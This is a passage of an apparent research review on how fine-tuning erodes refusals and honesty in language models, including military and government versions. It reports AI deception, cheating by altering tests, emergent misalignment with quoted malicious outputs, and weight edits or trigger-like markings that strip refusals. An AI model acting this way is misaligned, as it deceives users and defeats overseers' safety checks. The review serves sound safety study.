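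So the opening words matter a great deal, though the first of those versions still answered a third of the harmful requests after apologising. Guo and colleagues also infer that the tuned models still recognised harm, since an apology adds no information about what is harmful. That inference is weaker, because an apology might also push a model towards declining harmless questions.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the training examples more likely, and if refusals depend on the same weights, some of those changes will weaken refusals. Researchers can track this through a "refusal direction", r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), where each μ is the model's average internal activity on that kind of request. The further the activity points along r, the more the model tends to refuse. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs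 Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B-chat with a medical model trained from it, and found that the signal in this direction had weakened by about a quarter at a middle layer. The medical model still refused every request in a set of 100 plainly worded harmful ones, so a weaker signal does not always change whether a model refuses.

Clients could prevent some of the damage by screening out the training examples that conflict most with safety. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how much their training updates conflicted with safety, then trained on the 100 that conflicted least. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A different ranking method helped less, and it did not help one version of the model at all. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself rather than from a few bad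 examples. This is consistent with work by Ponkshe and colleagues, cited by Seth and colleagues, which could not cleanly separate the weight changes that serve safety from those that serve capability.

Guo and colleagues favour a third account, which they call routing. It runs as follows:

1. The model reads a request, and its middle layers register that the request is harmful.
2. Its last layers turn that recognition into a preference for refusing over complying.
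3. The preference decides the first token, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

On this view, training on harmless data leaves the first step intact but disrupts the second. To check this, the team decoded which response the model was tending towards after each layer. In the tuned model, the tendency to refuse still grew through the middle and late layers, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended higher.

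They then copied internal states from the original model into the tuned one while both processed the same request. Copying the final layer's state restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but this would have worked wherever the damage arose, because the final state determines the next token almost directly. Copying earlier states restored less, which suggests that the tuned model's later layers overrode them.

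The team also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each part of the network, they computed g, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, averaged the matrix gg^T over 100 harmful requests, and took the largest eigenvalue of the average. A large eigenvalue means that a small weight change in the worst direction would alter the refusal a lot. After harmless training, the eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold in the same measurement for science questions. Part of that rise may be a symptom of weakened refusals, since these gradients tend to grow whenever a refusal becomes unlikely.

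The first-token and routing accounts are compatible, because the effects of routing would appear in the first token. The two teams disagree about where the damage is. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers. Chhabra and colleagues measured the weakening at a middle layer and found that almost none of it came from that layer's own weights, so it must have arisen earlier. The teams used different models, training data and measurements, and each may be right about its own case. If both are right, a client could not rely on checking one fixed place inside a tuned model for damage.

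### Why the results differ so much

The method and amount of training explain some of the spread. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of retraining every weight, training on 100 examples left Llama's harmful compliance at 2.4%, slightly lower than before, but training on 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. The model family also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B reached only 9.1% with 5,000 examples. The ministry's several thousand reports would put it in the range where LoRA protected Qwen's refusals but not Llama's.

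Paramkusham also used LoRA, on more examples than that, and saw little damage, possibly because those add-ons changed only the attention modules, which move information between tokens. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest change in the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately. Neither study tested this explanation. The requests also differed, since Paramkusham's were all plainly worded while the seven sets that Seth and colleagues used include adversarial ones.

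The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After medical training, the Llama-3.1-8B model in the table refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both standard test sets. Someone who ran only HarmBench would have called the model fairly safe. Seth and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues found similar disagreements within a single model family in a 2026 audit of publicly released fine-tunes.

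Scoring errors can make a model's refusals appear to collapse when they haven't. Paramkusham counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but", and at first reported that legal training had raised Llama 3.2 1B's harmful compliance to 70.2%. The model's refusals used curly apostrophes, which the scoring program did not recognise, and correcting the error lowered the figure to 10.2%.

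### What carries over to frontier models

Guo and colleagues leave open whether their results hold at frontier scale. Direct evidence at that scale is thin, consisting mainly of the 2023 result and Anthropic's remark about the broad effects of narrow training. Together they make it unwise to assume that a large model is immune, but neither shows how much a current model's refusals would weaken after training on professional documents.

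Unlike most of the teams described here, a developer that tunes its own model can repeat its original safety tests and mix some of its original alignment data into the new training data. Aloe's developers did the latter with safety examples of their own. Strengthening alignment before fine-tuning is a less certain protection, since 100 harmless examples weakened Llama's refusals even after it had been trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples. But that experiment retrained every weight of a small model, and a developer could choose a method that changes the model less.

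No developer has published refusal rates for a frontier model before and after tuning it on a government's documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether a government version would behave more like the medical model whose unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 4.8% or the one whose unsafe answers rose to 61.2%.

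## Can refusals be relaxed in one field and kept in the others?

A government client usually wants a model that answers more questions in the client's own field and still refuses dangerous requests elsewhere. The ministry, for example, wants help with missile parts but not with phishing emails. Whether a developer can make this selective change is uncertain. The evidence comes from experiments on open models and from a few cybersecurity models that OpenAI offers to approved users.

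### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and their main author had spent 20 years in Special Forces. The researchers work at EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they argue that such models should reach zero refusals. They therefore have an interest in showing that general models refuse too much.

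The veterans chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model would probably refuse. The results therefore show how models handle the most sensitive part of military work, and a soldier would get fewer refusals on an ordinary day.

To score the responses, the team's software first looked for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't". A second model then sorted the responses that contained one. A response counted as a refusal if the tested model declined for safety or policy reasons, and as a deflection if it gave only a generic reply or changed the subject. The team counted blank responses separately because a runtime filter had probably caused them. The test did not check whether the answers were correct.

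The public models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the questions. The table shows a selection. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few responses said that the model lacked the necessary information.

| Public model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
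| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Changing the filter settings might have recovered many of the blank responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it would not have helped with GPT-5.2, where the model itself declined almost every question. Deflections may be worse for an analyst than refusals, because the analyst may not notice that the model has withheld something. All these models were general versions, and the newest are about a year old, so current models may refuse more or less often.

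### Removing refusals from a military model

EdgeRunner had already fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for military use. The fine-tuned model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. Unlike some of the medical models described earlier, the fine-tuned model kept almost all its refusals on the questions tested. A client therefore cannot rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove the refusals it dislikes.

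EdgeRunner's other military model, a fine-tune of Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% of the questions. The team did not test the original Mistral model, so the effect of fine-tuning on this rate is unknown.

The team then edited the weights of its 20-billion-parameter model to reduce refusals. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks, such as combat medicine and logistics, fell by an average of 2%. From the company's point of view, this was an improvement with little loss of performance, though the edited model still refused 29% of the questions.

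FitzGerald and colleagues did not separately test plainly harmful requests, so their main result does not show whether the edited model answers only more military questions or more requests of every kind. They did record how often each edited version refused a set of non-military prompts, presumably harmful ones, that they had used while making the edit. The table compares four versions, from the lightest edit to a much heavier one. The third row is the version with the 66.5-point gain, and the last two columns show changes relative to the unedited model.

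| Non-military prompts refused | Veterans' questions answered | Other military tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| 87% | 29.6% | +0.3% | −6.9% |
| 57% | 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| 10% | 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

Refusals of non-military prompts fell along with refusals of military ones, which suggests that the edit weakened refusal in general. The version in the second row came closest to a selective change, since it answered almost 30% of the veterans' questions and still refused 87% of the other prompts. But the team used these prompts to make the edit, so the figures are weaker evidence than results on new prompts would be.

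The average scores also hide a loss on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks the true answer over a popular misconception. The third version scored 13% lower on it than the unedited model, although its average over seven general tests fell by only 2.3%. The lower score may reflect lost knowledge more than dishonesty, but an intelligence agency would want to know about it in either case.

The same study also used a set of 1,047 questions written by an AI model, many of which have no answer because they contain invented terms or leave out essential facts. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare system without naming the carrier. The unedited model refused 95% of this set. The edited model answered 76% and never declined for lack of information, whereas Meta's Llama 4 Scout declined for that reason 12% of the time. The edited model probably invented some answers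 where the unedited model would have refused, though the team left that analysis for later work.

FitzGerald and colleagues write that a military model can and should keep many safety behaviours, such as those on harassment and personal information, and should lose only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. They would prefer to build a military model whose later training never includes the obstructive safety examples. They have not tested whether such a model would keep its other refusals.

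Their proposal also assumes that acceptable and unacceptable requests fall into different categories, but often they will not. A request for help planning an attack on civilians is in the same field as many legitimate questions about targeting, and a lawful military would want its model to decline it. If a developer left out all safety training about physical violence, the model would get no training in telling the two apart.

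### How learning to answer can spread to harmful requests

Most of the ordinary professional data in earlier experiments consisted of questions a model would have answered anyway. A defence client's training data may differ, because the client wants the model to answer questions it now refuses. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training replaces a refusal with a harmless answer. The model could learn only to answer that kind of question, or it could learn to refuse less in general.

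Their clearest experiment used ordinary harmless instructions, to which they added words that often occur in dangerous requests. The added words made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct likely to refuse. The team then trained the model to give the original harmless answers, and varied only where the added words stood:

- In one dataset, four added words stood together at the end of each instruction. The model initially refused 94% of these instructions. After training, it complied with 5% of 520 harmful requests.
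- In the other, the same four words were scattered through the instruction. The model initially refused 91%. After training, it complied with 69% of the harmful requests.

Before any training, the model complied with about 1% of harmful requests. The two datasets contained the same words and answers and drew almost the same number of refusals, but harmful compliance differed by a factor of fourteen.

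Wang and colleagues explain the gap by what the model could learn from each dataset. If the suspicious words always come at the end, the model can fit the training examples by learning to ignore the end of the instruction, without changing its other refusals. If the words can appear anywhere, no such simple rule is available, and the easiest way to fit the examples is to become less inclined to refuse in general.

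The initial refusals also mattered. When the team scattered only one word through each instruction, the model at first refused 33% of the instructions and later complied with 11% of the harmful requests. Compliance therefore seems to spread widely to harmful requests only when the model often refuses at first and no cue confines the compliance.

The team ran each condition only once, on one model with eight billion parameters, and the study's other models were smaller, with three and four billion. The 64-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences between conditions could be. The team also counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the 69% may have been useless to a wrongdoer.

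The explanation remains unproven. Wang and colleagues tried to check it by training the model to refuse a similar set of harmless questions. If the switch from refusing to answering causes the damage, this training should leave safety intact. Harmful compliance fell to zero, but one of the resulting models refused every ordinary question and the other refused two-thirds of them. The team accepts that the test is inconclusive because the models refused so indiscriminately.

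The team also trained models on 1,000 harmless questions that shared no cue but were more likely than usual to provoke a refusal. Harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B rose to 94%. The answers averaged 2.8 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many were only partly helpful to someone with bad intentions.

Two ordinary checks would have missed this damage. A standard safety classifier flagged none of the training examples as harmful, so a developer screening a client's data for dangerous content would have let them through. The tuned model refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from 3.0%, so users would have noticed nothing unusual in everyday work.

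The study gives no safe threshold for the number of such examples. In a three-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance was 94% when all 1,000 training examples were of the risky kind and 15% when half of them were. But adding 1,000 examples of maths problems or summarised conversations to the 1,000 risky ones still left harmful compliance above 80%. Half the examples were risky in these mixtures too, so the proportion alone does not predict the outcome. The number of risky examples and the nature of the others may also matter.

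### Could a classification marking confine the change?

Government documents often carry a classification marking such as "SECRET", usually in a fixed place, and the software around a model could add a line stating the user's verified role. If every training example included such a cue, the model might learn to answer sensitive questions when the cue is present and to behave as before when it is missing. Wang and colleagues did not test markings or roles, so this is an inference from their keyword result.

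The comparison is imperfect. In the experiment, the words at the end of the instruction had caused the refusals, so the model only had to ignore them. A model refuses a question about missile parts because of the question's content, not a marking, and that content runs through the whole sentence, much like the scattered words. The model would have to learn to treat the marking as permission, which is a different and perhaps harder rule.

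A client also could not easily tell before training whether a dataset offers a cue that will confine the change to one field. Wang and colleagues know of no measure that shows this. The outcome may also depend on when training stops. In their three-billion-parameter model, the words at the end of the instruction at first raised harmful compliance, but it largely fell back as training continued. A client that stopped too early might therefore get a general loss of refusals from a dataset that would have produced a narrow one with more training.

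Even a cue that worked perfectly would control only when the model relaxes its refusals, not which requests it then helps with. On a classified network, nearly every document and user may carry the marking, so the model's refusals would almost always be relaxed. The ministry's phishing email would carry the same marking as the question about missile parts.

Someone could also supply the cue without permission. An insider could type the marking into an unrelated request, or an attacker could plant it in a document the model reads. A role that the login system verifies and inserts is harder to fake, as long as the same text can't be entered through requests or documents. Neither would help if someone stole the weights, because the thief would control everything the model reads.

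The cue would also complicate safety testing, because a tester who left out the marking would see the refusals of the General version and could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Security researchers use the word "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A model that relaxes its refusals under a marking would work similarly, although the client and developer would have agreed to it.

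### Cybersecurity models for vetted users

A developer can instead make a separate permissive model and restrict who may use it. OpenAI has done this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders rely on the same knowledge. Network defenders often need to reproduce an attack to check that a repair works, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have encountered high refusal rates across frontier models.

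OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company offered in May. The public received GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders received the same model with looser filters, which still blocked malicious activity such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group received GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks rather than more capable.

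In August, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to refuse less and to perform better on some specialised tasks. Both cyber models are frontier models that their developer trained to refuse less in one field, which makes them a much closer parallel to a Government version than an eight-billion-parameter Llama is. They are not strictly Government versions, because approved companies can use them too.

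OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares four arrangements on an internal set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the General version, with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for approved users, with those filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

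Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because the model refused nearly every request. OpenAI had to change the weights to get the large increase. The company says looser filters do help with more routine defensive work, so a client with modest needs might not need a retrained model.

The special training had at least one side effect. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the cyber model's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

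These results show that a developer can remove most refusals of a chosen kind from a frontier model, but they do not show that the model still refuses other kinds of request as before. OpenAI measured over-refusal among approved users. Its August announcement gives no rate of harmful compliance for requests that even those users should not make, and no refusal rates for other fields, such as biological weapons. OpenAI said it would later publish a system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests.

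OpenAI already uses tests that could answer this question. Its system card for the general GPT-5.5 gives separate scores for extremism, hate, violence, self-harm and other categories, and its card for GPT-5.6 also covers disallowed content. If OpenAI ran the same tests on the cyber versions, comparing the scores in each category would show whether the relaxation had spread beyond cybersecurity.

Someone would still have to read the failures. OpenAI traced one low score in the hate category to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Intelligence analysts routinely make such requests, so a Government version might look less safe on this test only because it translated the text as asked.

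OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safety requirements according to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Under it, OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". The Next Web points out that the framework governs capability and not who gets access. A model can therefore go from completing 1.5% of advanced requests to completing 95% without any change in its rating.

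OpenAI manages the difference with controls around the model. It verifies users' identities, monitors their activity, restricts them to approved uses and requires legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual users to have hardware security keys. The company acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks of misuse and misaligned behaviour. Identity checks do little to prevent misaligned behaviour. For that risk, OpenAI recommends isolated test environments and a review of risky actions before the model carries them out.

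Governments now use OpenAI's cybersecurity technology. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with the company's help. The most advanced model is not necessarily the most permissive one. If a government ran a permissive model on a classified network that the developer could not see, the government would have to monitor the model and enforce the approved uses itself.

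## Does narrow fine-tuning change honesty and other values?

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers questions it has no reason to refuse. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to give malicious answers to everyday questions. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. For an intelligence agency, the most worrying form is dishonesty, which an analyst may not notice. Researchers have studied the effect in open models and in General versions of OpenAI's models, but nobody has published such a study of a Government version.

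### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's team collected 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. The team fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o (which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time), on these examples and then asked them about other subjects. One answer was that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). When a user complained about a husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

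GPT-4o almost never gave such answers before the training. Afterwards, it gave them 20% of the time on a small set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one. The lower figure is the better guide because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the team picked the eight questions in the small set for the interesting behaviour they brought out.

The comparison models narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes three:

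- A model that received the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so training on code was not the problem.
- Another model received the same insecure code, but its users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. It showed no misalignment either, which suggests that the model was learning from what the answers implied about the assistant as well as from the code.
- A "jailbroken" model had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than this one did, yet it did worse on open questions, on tests of deception and on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

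### Why a narrow lesson might spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. They compared each feature's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, and named the one that most strongly controlled misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

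One explanation is that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of speaker, including careless or malicious ones who would hand over flawed code without a warning. When the model is fine-tuned on examples of such code, strengthening these personas is an easy way to fit them. The same personas also lie, insult people and recommend crimes, so the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

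A post on the Alignment Forum, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes instead that fine-tuning merely breaks the restraint added by alignment training, so the model falls back on its default behaviour. One of the OpenAI experiments counts against this. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before they trained it on bad advice, it gave harmful answers to 7% of their questions, but only in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version after the same training. If missing restraint were enough, it should have been broadly misaligned from the start. However, that version had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, so the experiment does not rule out the post's explanation entirely.

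On either account, the bad behaviour is partly there before fine-tuning begins. As evidence, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Which models and data are at risk

Wang and colleagues produced stronger misalignment with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects than with insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Some harmless data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, induced it with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

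These datasets were mostly synthetic, and ordinary human error seems much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code and poor answers written by people. Excluding training runs that left the model incoherent, fewer than 1% of the model's answers were misaligned. The ministry's old reports probably resemble this data more than deliberately wrong advice. The comparison would be less reassuring if the ministry had another AI model write the training answers and many were subtly wrong.

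Many narrow fine-tunes cause no broad change. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the models trained on insecure code became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversation making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers.

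But the two models that failed consistently in Schreiber and Goldstein's test were also the largest instruction-trained ones, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Across all the models tested, including GPT-4o, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested there: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights.

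*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much fine-tuning changed it. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, and the two newest models changed least. However, their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they could not test whether the risk rises in models with more than 200 billion. Frontier models are probably at least that large, so results from small models are a poor reason for confidence in either direction.

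The type of data can also matter more than size. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned their models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. Their test included questions about safety and harm, so part of that result may reflect what the models learned directly from the medical advice, rather than misalignment spreading to new subjects.

### Being wrong and being deceptive

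Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used a test called MASK to tell deception from ignorance. It first asks a neutral question, then asks about the same matter in a situation that rewards lying. For example, a model may know that a product is under investigation for harmful substances, but tell a customer that it is healthy. In the team's notation, the model M is dishonest if

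M(x under pressure) ≠ M(x), where M(x) = b.

Here x is the question and b is the model's "belief", which in practice means the answer it gives to the neutral version.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct or wrong answers in three fields. On factual questions asked under pressure, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct maths answers and 34.3 after training on wrong ones. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Training on insecure code lowered the score for resisting requests to spread disinformation from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong maths answers raised it.

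A second test, DeceptionBench, checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning and its answer to a neutral question. The table gives the share of deceptive answers, which was 26.9% for the untuned model.

| Field | After correct training data | After subtly wrong data | After severely wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
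| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Fine-tuning on wrong data usually made the model modestly more deceptive, though severely insecure code did not change its rate of deception. Fine-tuning on correct data did not make the model more deceptive in any field.

Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary instructions. With 2% wrong advice, the deception rate of Qwen2.5-7B was 22.8%, compared with 18.9% after the ordinary instructions alone and 21.7% for the untuned model. The percentages imply a test of roughly 180 prompts, so the difference between 22.8% and 18.9% is about seven answers. With 20% wrong advice, the rate reached 26.3%. Llama's rate showed no clear increase until the share of wrong advice was 30%, and at 50% it was back to its starting level. Hu and colleagues warn that very small amounts of bad data can make a model dishonest, but these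 figures only weakly support that claim.

The models' scores on knowledge, maths and programming tests stayed about the same or rose in these mixtures, so a client that tested only its tuned model's competence would not have noticed any loss of honesty.

The clearest separation between error and deception comes from Domingues and colleagues. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and hallucination (inventing facts), and left out questions from the field in which they had trained each model. For each kind they calculated

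Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad.

Fine-tuning made Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, more deceptive but no more prone to invent facts. Averaged over the training datasets, its Δ was 0.425 for deception and only 0.001 for hallucination. Its general abilities did not decline. The deception figure needs careful reading because all eight models gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception questions before fine-tuning. For a model that started at 60%, a Δ of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77%. Two other reasons for caution are that AI judges did the scoring and that each model had only one training run per dataset.

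Deception rose in every model in that study, although the increase in Qwen3.8-27B was negligible. The training method changed only some parts of that model, which may be why it barely changed on any measure. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change. The evidence of dishonesty therefore comes from training on bad answers, so a client with accurate data has less reason to worry.

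Evidence on honesty in frontier-class models is limited to GPT-4o and a small OpenAI reasoning model. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and untruthful answers on TruthfulQA by 19.5 points.

### Admitting ignorance and pleasing the user

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models admit ignorance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 cheating answers to programming tasks, such as ones that altered the automatic tests meant to check them. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it lacked. It also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, and was more willing to remove safety checks in hypothetical scenarios. A version of o3-mini, a reasoning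 model, that had learned to cheat through trial and error also became worse on the tool and safety-check questions, but did not invent more facts.

A government version could learn similar habits if its training rewarded answers that merely looked complete. None of these teams measured calibration, so it is unclear whether narrow training also makes a model's stated confidence less accurate.

Training on user ratings may also make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues had AI models play the clients of an AI therapist and rate its replies, then trained Llama on the highest-rated replies. Some simulated clients were "biased", meaning they had harmful wishes or beliefs. The deception rate was 27.9% when no clients were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, and 36.5% when all were. The small differences could be chance, and simulated clients are a poor substitute for real ones. Still, an agency that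 trained its model on analysts' ratings would face a related problem if the analysts preferred answers that confirmed their existing views.

### Vision-language models and the limits of repair

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (February 2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Gemma3-4B reads both images and text, as a model for analysing surveillance photographs would. The researchers then tested it on 250 questions about everyday images and 150 text questions, none of them on the training subject. The model answered each question three times, and an AI judge scored the worst answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment.

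The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 with images, but reached only 41.2 on text alone. With a smaller LoRA add-on, the text score stayed close to zero while the image score rose sharply, so a client that tested an image-reading model only with text could miss the damage completely.

Gulati and Raval then tried to repair the model without using any knowledge of what had damaged it:

| Model | Misalignment score on images |
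|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 |
| After harmful training | 70.7 |
| After further training on about 2,000 harmless examples | 40.8 |
| With the harmful direction in its activity suppressed during use | 50.4 |

Harmless training thus undid about two-fifths of the damage. Suppression, which does not change the weights, did less, and in one part of the model stronger suppression made the answers worse again. The paper calls its subject an "agent", but the model only answered questions. The paper's scores measure general misalignment, not honesty in particular, and its worst-of-three method overstates the misalignment a user would see on average.

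Wang and colleagues had far more success with GPT-4o. After the insecure-code training, 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The two teams used very different models, training data and scoring, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

Some of GPT-4o's apparent recovery may also depend on how the tester asks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples and then found almost no bad answers to standard questions. When they asked for answers in a format resembling the original code training, the rate of bad answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

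The difference was much larger when the training dataset mixed insecure code with harmless conversation. When 20% of the dataset was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions but 22.3% of questions in the code-like format.

### Would defence work have the same effect?

Some government work resembles the risky training data. Offensive cyber units want code that exploits flaws, deception planners want convincing falsehoods, and wargamers need someone to play the enemy. Influence operations combine falsehood with manipulation. No one appears to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model on real tasks of this kind, so what follows is inferred from the nearest cases.

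The most important difference between Betley's data and training data for government cyber work is who gets hurt. In Betley's data, the assistant harmed its own user, who had asked for working code and received code with a hidden flaw. A cyber officer who asks for an exploit and gets one has not been deceived. Betley's educational model is therefore the closer comparison, and it showed no broad misalignment.

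Tan and colleagues added an instruction openly asking for the bad behaviour to every training example, then removed it before testing. This nearly eliminated the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects in three settings: insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. An instruction that only mentioned code, without describing the fault, did not help. The researchers think an explicit request makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. By the same logic, military training data that stated who had authorised a task, and why, might be safer than the same data without that explanation.

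Later tests show a limit to this protection. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on standard questions. But when they added a note that the request was for a class and for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The same team's other experiments are closer to deception planning and enemy role-play. For deception, the team trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. With that instruction present, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the model itself had written the wrong answers used in training, and in that version an instruction to answer correctly caused no misalignment. Training a model for deception planning would teach it to help its user mislead someone else, which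 might generalise differently from training it to lie to the user.

The role-play experiment used 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but they nearly always did when given that one. Some also did so when told only to be funny while role-playing. A wargame would name its character openly, so the model would be less likely to link that character with role-play in general. None of these experiments closely matches influence operations.

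Misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training data might seldom surface in a general version, but it could surface more often in a government version, whose users write such prompts in their daily work. If the training examples carried a classification marking, tests without that marking could miss this misalignment as easily as they could miss relaxed refusals.

### What refusal tests miss

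Betley's insecure-code model refused when the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, and they discovered how much it had changed only after they asked it harmless questions. In a more systematic case, Gemma-4-31B's deception score rose by 0.425, while its refusal rate changed by less than one percentage point and its score for dangerous content rose by only 0.032. Testing it with the ministry's 200 harmful requests would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

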